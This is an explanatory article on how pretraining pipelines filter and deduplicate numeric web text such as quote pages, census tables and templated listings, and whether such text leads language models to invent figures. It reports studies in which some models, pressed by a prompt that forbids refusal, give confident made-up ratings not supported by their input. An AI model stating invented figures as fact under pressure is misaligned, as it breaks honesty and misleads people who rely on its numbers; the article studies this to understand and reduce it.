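# Numeric boilerplate in web pretraining data and the figures language models invent

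## Numbers in web text and the figures models invent

Numeric boilerplate is web text that consists mostly of numbers, such as stock tickers, visitor counters, price lists, and page templates that a database fills with values. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from trillions of words of web text, and some of this boilerplate gets into the training data despite heavy filtering. The same models sometimes state precise figures that nobody ever measured or published. Whether the boilerplate contributes to these invented figures is an open question. It is also unclear how much useful data would be lost by removing it, because the useful numbers on the web often look much like the useless ones.

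Take a quote page for a company that does not exist:

```
Halvorsen Marine (HVM)
Prev close 41.55    Last 41.87    Change +0.32
Volume 1,204,311
Prices delayed by at least 15 minutes.
```

A model receives this page as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token actually on the page. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares this to ordinary classification at every position. The loss at one position is −log p(next token | all tokens before it), and training lowers the total over the corpus.

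Some numbers on the Halvorsen page are much easier for a model to learn to predict than others. After "Last", the previous close makes 41 or 42 likely, but nothing on the page determines the cents. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the hundred possible endings has a loss of log 100, about 4.6, on the cents, and training on more quote pages will not lower it much. The change of +0.32 is easier because the model can get it by subtracting one of the two preceding prices from the other. The "15" in the last line is the same on every page of the site, so a model soon memorizes it.

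Language models treat numbers like any other text. They predict them token by token, as *DEL* (2026), a paper on digit prediction, describes. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) points out that the standard loss treats number tokens as unrelated labels. If the true last digit is 7, probability placed on 6 raises the loss exactly as much as probability placed on 0. Researchers have proposed adding loss terms that penalise numerical distance.

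A flat spread of probability over the cents is a perfectly good prediction. The trouble starts when the model writes text of its own. The software then picks one token at a time, and out comes "41.23", with no trace of how flat the spread was. Apart from an occasional "N/A", quote pages contain no examples of leaving the figure out. (There is also a statistical argument that some invention would follow even from flawless training data.)

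Training of this kind on a very large corpus is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to useful work such as answering questions. Boilerplate enters mainly during pretraining, but post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" or weaken that habit. A result about base models therefore does not automatically hold for chat assistants.

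### From crawled page to training text

Most open pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for nearly every step from archive to training text.

| Stage | What it does | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | An extractor turns each page's HTML code into plain text | 252.6 billion |
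| Heuristic filters and language identification | Fixed rules drop spam, very short or long pages, and pages with too many symbols or too few letters; a small classifier keeps English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Drops identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Drops pages that differ only slightly, for example in a header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Cuts repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy | 9.7 billion |
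| Quality classifier and mixing | Scores the text, then sets the share of each topic and quality level | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty contributes to the final mix, though a large part of the loss consists of repeated copies.

The Halvorsen page could drop out at several of these stages. Extractors handle tables differently. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that jusText, a common one, generally removes them, which on a page laid out as a table would delete the prices and leave the footer. If the prices survive, the page would probably fail a heuristic filter because it has few letters for its length, unless the site had added a paragraph or two about the company. Exact deduplication would not remove the page, since its prices change from one day's copy to the next. The last line alone is too short for the passage cutter to remove, since it is far below 500 bytes. The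 Olmo team trained their quality classifier to favour text that resembles chat and question-and-answer data, so a bare quote page should score badly. In their separate pipeline for academic PDFs, they simply dropped any document with more than 20% numbers or more than 30% tables.

Mixing is the stage where developers decide how much of each surviving kind of text the model sees. The Olmo team sorted their web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To set the topic proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and fitted a regression to predict which mix would lead a model to give the highest probability to the correct answers to benchmark questions. This score doesn't measure whether a model would say "I don't know", so developers could choose a mix that makes models invent more figures and not notice.

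It is hard to say how much numeric boilerplate survives, because the published inventories use other categories. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 page formats, after heuristic filtering and deduplication. Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens, content listings such as catalogues and search results 7.9%, structured data such as tables and datasheets 2.1%, and legal notices 0.6%. These shares are at best a loose upper bound on boilerplate in the formats where it is most likely to appear, since many product pages are mostly prose. Selecting pages with either of two popular quality classifiers reduced the share of product pages, but the classifiers differed on structured data. FineWeb-Edu, which scores educational value, cut product pages to 4.1% and raised structured data to 2.8%, while the DCLM classifier cut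 them to 2.8% and 1.8% respectively.

### Tickers, footers and tables

Three kinds of numeric text need separate treatment, because a model can do quite different things with them.

Tickers and counters contain values that are effectively random to a model. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how common hard-to-predict tokens are by continuing the pretraining of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracking the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. About 51% were easy throughout, 26% became clearly easier, 12% became harder, and 11% stayed hard, which Lin and colleagues attributed to likely randomness in the text. These shares would be different for financial pages. When they then trained only on the tokens with the most left to learn, the small model's average accuracy on mathematics tests was 16.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.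 That suggests training on unlearnable tokens hurts performance, though some of the gain came from the selection method, which relied on a second model trained on high-quality mathematical text.

Footers and notices, by contrast, repeat the same wording and numbers across many pages, and the model memorises them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of what language models reproduce word for word, treats any memorised sequence with at least six copies in the training data as a candidate for recitation. The ordinary-language text in that group consists largely of web page boilerplate, liturgy, and software licences and other legal wording. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a footer's figures correctly, and perhaps in places where they do not belong.

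Web designers use the HTML table tag mostly for layout, and only a small share of tables hold useful numbers, such as town populations or company accounts. According to the survey *Web Table Extraction, Retrieval and Augmentation* (2020), a 2015 corpus drawn from Common Crawl contained 10.24 billion tables, of which 97.75% only arranged the page on the screen. Relational tables, which list many things with the same attributes, made up 0.9%, and entity tables, which describe one thing, made up 1.4%. The relational tables alone number about 90 million, and a filter that deletes every table removes them all.

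Form alone does not distinguish these kinds. The Halvorsen quote would probably pass for an entity table, since it lists the attributes of one company. But its last price holds for seconds and may appear on a single page, while last year's revenue in a table of accounts stays the same and appears on many pages. The quote page is also template text, which is wording repeated across many pages with only the names or numbers changed. A model can learn perfectly from such pages that a price follows "Last" without learning what the price is.

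### Fabricated figures and four separate abilities

A fabricated figure is a specific number that a model states as fact without support in its input or in the world. It is a kind of hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations into two types and gives the example of a basketball report generated from a table of statistics. The table gives Houston 18 wins and 5 losses, but the report gives 18 and 4. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. The report also says that Houston has won six of its last seven games. This is an extrinsic hallucination because the table can neither confirm nor refute it. The claim may well be true, in which case the figure is not fabricated. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness to the source from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

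Whether a model invents figures depends on four abilities that studies often conflate. The first is reading a number in the prompt, such as the last price on a page the user has pasted in. The second is recalling a number from training, such as the population of Norway. The third is calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence, stated or internal, matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The fourth is abstention, which is declining to answer when it does not know the answer.

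De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, scored three of the four on the same seven models. They used recordings of volunteers who kept one hand in cold or warm water while reading neutral sentences aloud and, from time to time, rating their pain on a numerical scale. The models saw only transcripts. When the transcript included a spoken rating, every model extracted it at least about 94% of the time, with a calibration error of at most 0.1. When it held only a neutral sentence, with no rating to extract, six of the seven models abstained at least 99% of the time. De and Pavuluri then applied pressure, for instance with a prompt in which a physician needed a rating at once and refusal was "not an option". Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident scores 53% and 76% of the time, and the other five did so 15% of the time or less. Nothing in Gemini's earlier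 results had suggested this would happen. Abstention also depended on how the pressure was worded. Across equivalent wordings, one model's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100%.

Models that recall facts equally well can also differ in how often they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, classifies each response as aligned with the facts, hallucinated or abstained. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama hallucinated less because it abstained more, on about 31% of questions by subtraction, compared with under 3% for Gemma. Abstaining also leaves questions unanswered, and GPT-oss-20B, another model in the comparison, declined 56% of them.

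Calibration and abstention bear most directly on honesty. A model that recalls few figures misleads nobody if it abstains when it lacks one, but good recall won't stop a poorly calibrated model from inventing the figures it lacks. Experiments on training data seldom measure calibration or abstention. For example, *Beyond a Single Extractor* reports that adding tables to the last phase of training improves answers to questions about tables in the prompt. This result measures how well the model reads a table, not what it does when the table is missing.

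### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how many figures two models invent when their training data differ only in numeric boilerplate. Several studies have examined related questions.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text to which they had added 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Even at 20%, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, and average accuracy on four text-classification tasks, measured with a simple linear classifier, stayed within about a tenth of a point of the clean model's. A second kind of noise, concentrated on a narrow band of tokens and so easier to learn, lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the same test. That difference vanished when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, so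 it is weak evidence that partly learnable noise does more harm than pure noise. They drew the random tokens from the whole vocabulary, without the labels and layout that make a quote page look like a source of facts, and they did not test for invented figures.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) removed numerals from pretraining data in *Nothing from Something*. They pretrained one GPT-2-sized model on ordinary web text and another on a filtered version that kept 45.1% of the documents. The filter first rewrote numbers below one million as words, so that "50$" became "fifty dollars", and left common dates and times alone. It then dropped any text that still contained digits or mathematical symbols. The second model's training data therefore still described quantities in words, and the filter removed useful numeric text along with the boilerplate. Zeng and colleagues tested only arithmetic.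 They wanted to know whether a model trained on arithmetic without zero could infer how zero works, and it could not, with or without pretraining.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares filtered with unfiltered web text as computing power grows. It includes what it calls an initial study of factuality, and acknowledges that models trained on unfiltered text probably learn some inaccuracies in rare cases.

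*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), which examines models given further training on financial text, provides the closest link between template text and invented amounts. One of the fine-tuned models put "USD 1011 million" into half of its 240 outputs regardless of the input, while the base model never produced any of the boilerplate amounts. But fine-tuning concentrates a narrow set of documents in a short final stage of training, whereas in pretraining the same templates would be spread among trillions of other tokens.

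## Rules and line classifiers that delete numeric text

Most rules that delete numeric text are meant to remove something else, such as menus, spam or keyword lists. Few count digits. The rules usually drop a table because its lines are short and do not end in a full stop, which has little to do with whether its numbers are worth learning.

### The rules and their thresholds

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, was one of the first large web datasets for language models, and later pipelines still borrow its rules. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4 and describes these rules. They keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, then discard any page with fewer than five sentences. C4 contains almost no tables because table rows hardly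 ever end in a full stop, even though neither rule targets numbers.

The rules in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, apply to whole pages. At least 80% of a page's words must contain a letter. This rule affects numbers most directly, since "41.87" counts as a word without a letter. A page must also have 50 to 100,000 words, averaging 3 to 10 characters each, and include at least two of eight common English words (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with). Other rules limit hash signs, ellipses, bullet points and repeated passages.

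RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon models, adds rules for single lines. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) inspected extracted pages by hand and found many leftovers from buttons and social media widgets. Their filter deletes a line if it consists only of numerical characters, is a counter such as "3 likes", has just one word, or is mainly in capitals. If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, the filter deletes the whole page.

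FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from the company Hugging Face, combines several of these. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, took over Gopher's page rules and most of C4's, leaving out the punctuation requirement, and added three rules of their own. They drop a page if

- 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation,
- 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or
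- 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines (the paper's appendix gives this limit as 1%).

Newer pipelines vary these rules. *FLUX* (2026) deletes lines that are more than 99.9999% digits (in practice, all digits) and lines that contain only a date or a time. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, deletes lines that are "mostly numbers". *FineWeb2* (2025) extends FineWeb to other languages and adjusts the limit on words without letters for each language.

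### Two pages, line by line

The first page below is a longer version of the Halvorsen quote, with a week and a half of past prices. The second gives census counts for an invented county. For both, we assume that the extractor writes each table row on one line.

```
Halvorsen Marine (HVM)
Prev close 41.55 Last 41.87 Change +0.32
Volume 1,204,311
418 followers
Date Open Close Volume
02-Mar 41.10 41.32 988,150
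03-Mar 41.35 41.08 1,042,776
04-Mar 41.05 40.91 874,309
05-Mar 40.95 41.26 1,130,482
06-Mar 41.30 41.12 967,218
09-Mar 41.15 41.38 912,604
10-Mar 41.40 41.55 1,187,020
Prices delayed by at least 15 minutes.
```

```
Population of Osmere County by municipality
Municipality 2001 2011 2021
Ostwick 12,481 13,067 13,902
Fennby 4,902 4,755 4,610
Carrow 28,316 30,274 33,158
Dunmere 7,240 7,518 7,893
Larkham 51,807 55,462 60,119
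Pellow 3,365 3,290 3,148
Stanmoor 16,954 17,203 17,886
Thrale 9,071 9,446 9,982
Wexley 22,630 24,118 26,047
Census counts published by the county statistics office.
```

The quote page has 13 lines and 53 words, 26 of which contain a letter. The population page has 12 lines and 54 words, 24 of which contain a letter. The table shows the result of applying each rule separately.

| Rule | Quote page | Population page |
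|---|---|---|
| C4: keep punctuated lines, then require 5 sentences | 1 sentence left: dropped | 1 sentence left: dropped |
| Gopher: 50 to 100,000 words | 53: kept | 54: kept |
| Gopher: mean word length of 3 to 10 | 5.6: kept | 5.9: kept |
| Gopher: 80% of words contain a letter | 26/53 = 49%: dropped | 24/54 = 44%: dropped |
| Gopher: two of eight common words | none: dropped | "of", "the": kept |
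| RefinedWeb: line rules, 5% limit | loses "418 followers", 2/53 = 3.8% of words: kept | loses nothing: kept |
| FineWeb: more than 12% of lines punctuated | 1/13 = 7.7%: dropped | 1/12 = 8.3%: dropped |
| FineWeb: fewer than 67% of lines under 30 characters | 11/13 = 85%: dropped | 10/12 = 83%: dropped |
| FineWeb: few characters in duplicated lines | 0%: kept | 0%: kept |

Only the common-word test passes one page and rejects the other, and that difference is an accident of the footer's wording. If the footer read "Prices are delayed and are not to be relied on", the quote page would contain "and", "to" and "be" and would pass. Financial sites often have much longer disclaimers. RefinedWeb's line rules pick out the follower count, which is boilerplate, but leave all the prices in place. C4 removes every line of the quote page except the delay notice, which appears on every page of the site,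 and then drops the page for being too short.

Whether a page passes the letter rule depends on how much prose surrounds its numbers. A page with N words that lack a letter needs at least 4N words that have one. The quote page has 27 words without a letter, so it needs 108 with one, but it has only 26. If the site added a 90-word company profile in four one-sentence paragraphs, with no figures in it, the letter share would rise to 116/143, or 81%, and the page would pass. It would also pass FineWeb's line rules, with 5 of 17 lines punctuated and 11 of 17 (65%) short. Even C4 would keep the page, since it would have five sentences, but C4 would remove the prices. The other pipelines would keep all the prices.

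The rule would still delete the population page if it had the same 90 words, because that page needs 96. Each additional municipality adds three numbers and one name, which requires another 11 words of prose. The page for a county with 300 municipalities would need about 3,300 words of prose to keep its table. The rule is therefore most likely to delete long reference tables, which hold the most facts, and likely to keep a page that lists a few prices under a stock description of the company.

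Small layout changes matter just as much. Adding a column for 1991 would bring every row of the population table to at least 30 characters and cut the share of short lines from 83% to zero. If the extractor put each cell on its own line, every census count would become a number-only line and every place name a one-word line. RefinedWeb's rules would then flag 40 of the page's 54 words and discard the page.

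A rule against lines that are "mostly numbers" can also delete only some of a table's rows. If "mostly" means that digits make up more than half the characters, the rule deletes all seven rows of past prices. In the population table, it deletes the five largest towns (Ostwick, Carrow, Larkham, Stanmoor and Wexley) because their counts have five digits, so a model would train on only the four smaller places.

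None of these rules measures how long a number stays true. Comparing two crawls of the same web address would often distinguish short-lived numbers such as prices, which would have changed, from lasting ones such as census counts.

### How FineWeb tested its rules

Penedo and colleagues, who developed FineWeb, tested each version of the data by training two models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each and averaging their accuracy over eight benchmarks.

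The team began with C4's rules. The punctuation requirement produced the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday situation, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The rest of C4's rules together removed about 7% and did better than the punctuation requirement alone, so the team adopted those rules and left out the punctuation requirement.

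For their own rules, they computed more than 50 statistics on two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text. Where a statistic differed between the two, they set the limit in the range where the worse version had more pages. The limits therefore reflect what distinguishes advertisements and keyword lists from other pages, not whether a page's numbers are useful. This process gave 16 candidate rules, and those most relevant to tables are below.

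| Pages kept | Tokens removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85% |
| The same, or no line at all ends in punctuation | 5.82% | 42.72% |
| Few characters in duplicated lines | 12.47% | 42.78% |
| At most 67% of lines under 30 characters | 3.37% | 42.65% |
| At most 50% of lines under 30 characters | 11.17% | 42.53% |
| Average line of at least 56 characters | 6.48% | 42.12% |
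| The same, with half the failing pages spared | 3.24% | 42.93% |

(The main text gives 3.73% for the 67% rule, a figure that the appendix attaches to a slightly different limit. The last row is an interpretation of a variant that the appendix labels "0.5-sampling".)

The team chose the punctuation, duplicated-line and 67% short-line rules, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

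Of these tests, the first two rows of the table come closest to measuring the effect of removing tables from the training data. They differ only in how they treat pages on which no line ends in punctuation, a group that includes bare tables as well as menus and keyword lists. Those pages held 4.3% of all tokens, and removing them raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, which may be noise. The two versions of the line-length rule at the bottom differ by 0.81 points, and the version that removed fewer pages scored higher. Keeping half of the supposedly bad pages seems unlikely to help that much unless chance plays a large role or some of those pages are useful.

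The tests support using the three rules together, for the kind of skill the benchmarks measure. They don't show that missing punctuation alone is a good reason to delete a page. All eight benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can't decline a question or invent a figure. A rule that removed every population table on the web could therefore easily pass these tests.

The evidence for Gopher's rules is less specific. *Scaling Language Models* reports that models with 1.4 billion parameters predicted held-out text much better when trained on data filtered with the quality rules, but it tested the rules as a group, so the effect of the 80% letter rule alone is unknown. The models were also small, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that models trained on unfiltered text can outperform those trained on filtered text when both the model and the training run are large enough.

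In *Blu-WERP*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) ran a long list of filters in sequence on 3.6 billion tokens of web text and measured how much each removed as a share of the original. The 80% letter rule removed 0.26% and the common-word test 0.05%. FineWeb's punctuation rule removed 5.00% and its short-line rule 3.59%, together 33 times as much as the letter rule. Some of the difference comes from the order, since the letter rule ran after fifteen other filters and before the two FineWeb rules. Their extractor, jusText, had also already discarded many tables and passages with few common words. Even so, the rules on punctuation and line length seem the best place to look first for lost tables, although it is unknown how much of the 8.6% they removed was numeric.

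### Sparing pages that a classifier rates highly

One remedy is to let a quality classifier overrule the fixed rules. Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). In unfiltered text from 13 Common Crawl snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 127 billion tokens as high quality, meaning an educational score of at least 3 out of 5. A conventional set of filters removed 18.1% of those tokens, leaving 104 billion.

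The filters removed 23.9% of all the other tokens, calculated from the same counts. By the classifier's standard, they removed good text almost as often as ordinary text. The filters included rules from C4 and Gopher, as well as a small language model that rejects text too unlike Wikipedia and books, so the rules did not cause all of the loss.

Su and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Common Crawl made up 73% of the data, and the other 27% was the same for every model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

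| Filters applied to | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No pages | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only pages the classifier did not rate highly | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the highly rated pages raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points over filtering everything, and the other tests hardly changed. This makes sense if the rules had been discarding pages with facts needed for exam questions, while the other tests depend more on common sense. But there appears to be only one training run per setting, so a difference of a point or two could be luck. The exempted pages also may not have been numeric, since textbook pages full of bullet points or formulas could fail the same rules.

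The exemption probably would not save the Osmere table. The instructions used to create the classifier's training scores reward coherent writing on topics from the school curriculum, and a bare list of census counts has neither. An encyclopedia article about the county that included the same table would have a much better chance. But the classifier does not reject all tables, since it slightly raised the share of structured data in the measurements by Wettig and colleagues described earlier. Developers who want to keep reference tables could score a sample of them before deciding which rules to switch off.

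Su and colleagues also tried rewriting the lowest-quality pages instead of deleting them, using a language model with 12 billion parameters to put them in the style of Wikipedia. Training on the rewritten pages raised the average score over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced misinformation, and they did not check the new text against the originals. This is a particular risk for numeric pages, because if the model changes a census count or supplies a missing one, the training data will contain a fabricated figure in fluent prose that a boilerplate filter would not catch.

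### Judging one line at a time

A language model can judge a line by its meaning, which the fixed rules cannot. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, used one to look for low-quality lines that FineWeb's rules had missed. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 20,000 documents from FineWeb, in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines, and told it to mark each line as clean or describe what was wrong with it. The model created its own descriptions as it went, 547 in all.

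After some manual corrections, which mostly changed rare or doubtful labels back to "clean", another OpenAI model sorted the remaining labels into broad groups. This produced nine categories, including "clean".

| Category | Share of 328,472 lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% |
| Bibliographical and citation references | 2.67% |
| Promotional and spam content | 2.23% |
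| Contact and identification information | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface elements | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative content | 0.91% |
| Offensive or inappropriate content | 0.74% |

Two people checked the labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

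None of the categories is for numbers. Times, dates and phone numbers mostly fall under contact information, and part numbers and similar codes could go under specifications. Rows from a useful table might be in any of several groups, including the clean one. The shares therefore cannot be used to estimate how much numeric boilerplate is left in FineWeb. The sample had also already been through FineWeb's rules, which would have removed pages like the two above before the labelling began.

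Labelling the whole dataset with GPT-4o mini would have been expensive, so Henriksson and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier, based on DeBERTa-v3, to imitate its labels. On held-out test lines, the classifier identified 91% of those labelled clean, and 88% of the lines it classified as clean had that label. They then used it to score every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be clean.

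Unlike GPT-4o mini, the small classifier scores each line without the surrounding lines as context, which is a handicap with tables. "Ostwick 12,481 13,067 13,902" is a population record only in combination with the title and the row of years, which are on other lines. The classifier also scored conversational prose much higher than other text. The highest scores went to complete, chatty sentences, such as one about liking the look of a shirt, while "Also published as US20040168193" scored 0.0057, even though it states a correct and permanent fact about a patent. The delay notice on the quote page is a short grammatical sentence, so it might well score higher than any row of the census table.

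To test the effect on training, Henriksson and colleagues removed lines scoring below 0.5 in one version of the dataset, which cut it by 8%, and below 0.9 in another, which cut it by 25%. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on these and on the original, five times each, for the same number of steps. Models trained on either filtered version reached the original's best HellaSwag score about 6,000 steps earlier, a saving of 32%. The gain looks consistent across the five runs, but it is small. Both filtered versions finished at about 0.31, and guessing among HellaSwag's four endings gives 0.25. (The paper puts the final advantage at "0.1 points". That cannot be on the same scale, because the original would then have done worse than guessing.)

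The models were tested only on HellaSwag, where they choose the ending of a description. Training on more complete sentences and fewer fragments naturally helps with that task, and the result does not show whether the models knew fewer facts or handled numbers worse. Henriksson and colleagues also did not compare against a dataset with the same amount of text removed at random, which they list as future work. Random removal alone probably would not have produced the gain. But without that control, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the choice of lines and how much from the changed length and repetition of the data, since the models trained on the smaller datasets saw some text more than once.

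Testing the effect of numeric text would require a different split of the dataset. One version would leave out only lines made up largely of numbers, and another would leave out the same number of tokens from other low-scoring lines. Models trained on each version would then be asked for figures and allowed to answer "I don't know". Henriksson and colleagues have released the dataset with a score for every line, so most of the preparation is already done.

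## Removing copies of pages that differ only in their numbers

The rules described so far apply to each page separately. Deduplication compares pages with each other, which makes it the main tool against template text. Its weakness is that a program comparing wording will treat two pages on one template as copies even when they state different true figures.

Exact deduplication computes a hash of each page, a short code that depends on every character, and drops pages whose hashes match. It therefore keeps each day's Halvorsen quote page, because the numbers differ. Near-duplicate removal instead measures how much text two pages share.

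### Two flats on one template

Suppose an estate agent publishes this listing:

```
Two-bedroom flat for sale in the centre of Ostwick, a short walk
from the railway station. The asking price is £184,500 and the
floor area measures 61 square metres. The flat has gas central
heating, double glazing and a shared garden at the rear. Permit
parking is available on the street. Please contact our Ostwick
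office to arrange a viewing or request a brochure.
```

A second listing has the same wording, but the price is £212,000 and the floor area is 74 square metres. A typical pipeline cuts each text into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams, and compares the texts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two together. Each listing has 64 words, so it has 60 5-grams. Five contain the price and another five contain the floor area, which leaves 50 that are the same in both. Together the listings have 50 + 10 + 10 = 70 distinct 5-grams, so the similarity is 50/70, or 0.71.

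Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so pipelines estimate it with a technique called MinHash. A hash function gives each 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. If two pages have 70 distinct 5-grams between them and share 50, each of the 70 is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum only if that 5-gram is one of the 50 they share, so the chance of a match is 50/70, which is their Jaccard similarity.

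FineWeb's pipeline repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. It counts two pages as duplicates if all 8 minimums agree in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Penedo and colleagues chose these settings to catch pages that are at least 75% similar, and they report a 56% chance of a match at a similarity of 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. For the two flats, the chance is 63%, assuming the program compares the numbers as written.

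Any one listing is much less likely to survive on a large site. FineWeb links duplicates in chains, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three form one cluster, from which the program keeps one page at random. Among 1,000 flats listed on this template, each with its own price and area, a listing stays out of the big cluster only if each of its 14 groups contains at least one minimum from its own ten number-bearing 5-grams. The chance of that is (1 − (50/60)⁸)¹⁴, about 2.5%, so only about 26 of the 1,000 listings would survive, including the one kept from the cluster.

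Some pipelines check candidate pairs more closely. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) required the actual Jaccard similarity to exceed 0.8, which would keep both flats' pages. If the pages shared a little over 30 more words of description, they would exceed that limit. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ends with a check based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. That check would still treat the flats' pages as duplicates, because they differ in only 2 words out of 64.

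Pages with little text besides numbers are much less likely to be removed. The short Halvorsen quote page at the start has fifteen 5-grams, and only four of them contain none of the day's numbers. The next day's page would share only those four out of 26 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.15, so the two pages would have almost no chance of matching. Near-duplicate removal thus deletes wordy templates but leaves the barest numeric pages to the heuristic filters.

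### Replacing the numbers before comparing

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a Facebook pipeline that looks for repeated paragraphs instead of repeated pages. Before hashing a paragraph, the pipeline lowercases it, replaces numbers with 0, and strips punctuation and accents. "418 followers" and "972 followers" therefore become the same line, and the pipeline drops the repeat. Duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a crawl, and removing them also got rid of many menus, cookie warnings and contact details.

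The same step can remove a useful figure and leave the rest of its page in place. Suppose a site has one page per town, with the town's name in the title and its population on a separate line. One page has the line "Population: 13,902", and the page for Carrow has "Population: 33,158". Both lines become "population" followed by the same placeholder, so Carrow's page could keep its title and lose its population. The census table in the previous section would be more likely to keep its figures, because each row begins with a different place name. But if the extractor put every cell on its own line, "13,902" would match other five-digit numbers across the web.

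CCNet compares paragraphs only within blocks of about 3% of a crawl, so a common line can survive about 30 times per crawl, each time with a more or less arbitrary number. Wenzek and colleagues evaluated the dataset by training word representations and a language-understanding model on it, but neither test measures how removing the copies affected a model's knowledge of figures.

FineWeb's developers later tried a similar method. After ordinary deduplication, they removed repeated three-line spans, treating every number as 0 when comparing them. This cut 81% of the tokens, and models trained on the remaining text scored worse. Removing repeated single lines without replacing numbers also lowered scores, so the number replacement may not have been the cause.

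### Memorised templates with new numbers

Lee and colleagues provide the standard evidence that repeated text reappears in a model's output. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4, even though its makers had already deduplicated the dataset once. They flagged 3.04% of C4's pages as near-duplicates with MinHash, and the largest cluster had 250,933 pages. Much of this text was computer-generated and identical except for details such as places, products and dates. In one pair of near-duplicates, an airline advertises "roughly 6" flights a week from Halifax to Basel and "roughly 7" from Maui to Dubrovnik.

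"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate pages, and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training set, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the two deduplicated versions. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted text from other datasets at least as well as the model trained on the original.

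This measure counts only word-for-word copies, so if a model reproduced the airline's template but wrote "roughly 9", the sentence would not count as memorised, even though the number would be wrong. Lee and colleagues did not study the harms of deduplication, and they pointed out that some tasks, such as answering questions without a reference text, require memorisation.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) gives an example of the error that this measure misses. The study prompted OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, with the openings of passages that occur very often in its training data. One passage puts the average asking rent for industrial space in a place called Peterson at $5.94 per square foot a year, and at $5.63 for Class B buildings. The model reproduced the wording almost exactly but wrote $13.92 for both rents and changed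 Class B to Class A. The $13.92 may have come from the same template filled in for another town, but the study did not trace it.

Such cases were rare by the study's measure. The model's continuation matched the original word for word in 5.3% of the passages, and matched its sequence of parts of speech in 6.4%. The difference of about one percentage point includes swapped synonyms as well as swapped numbers.

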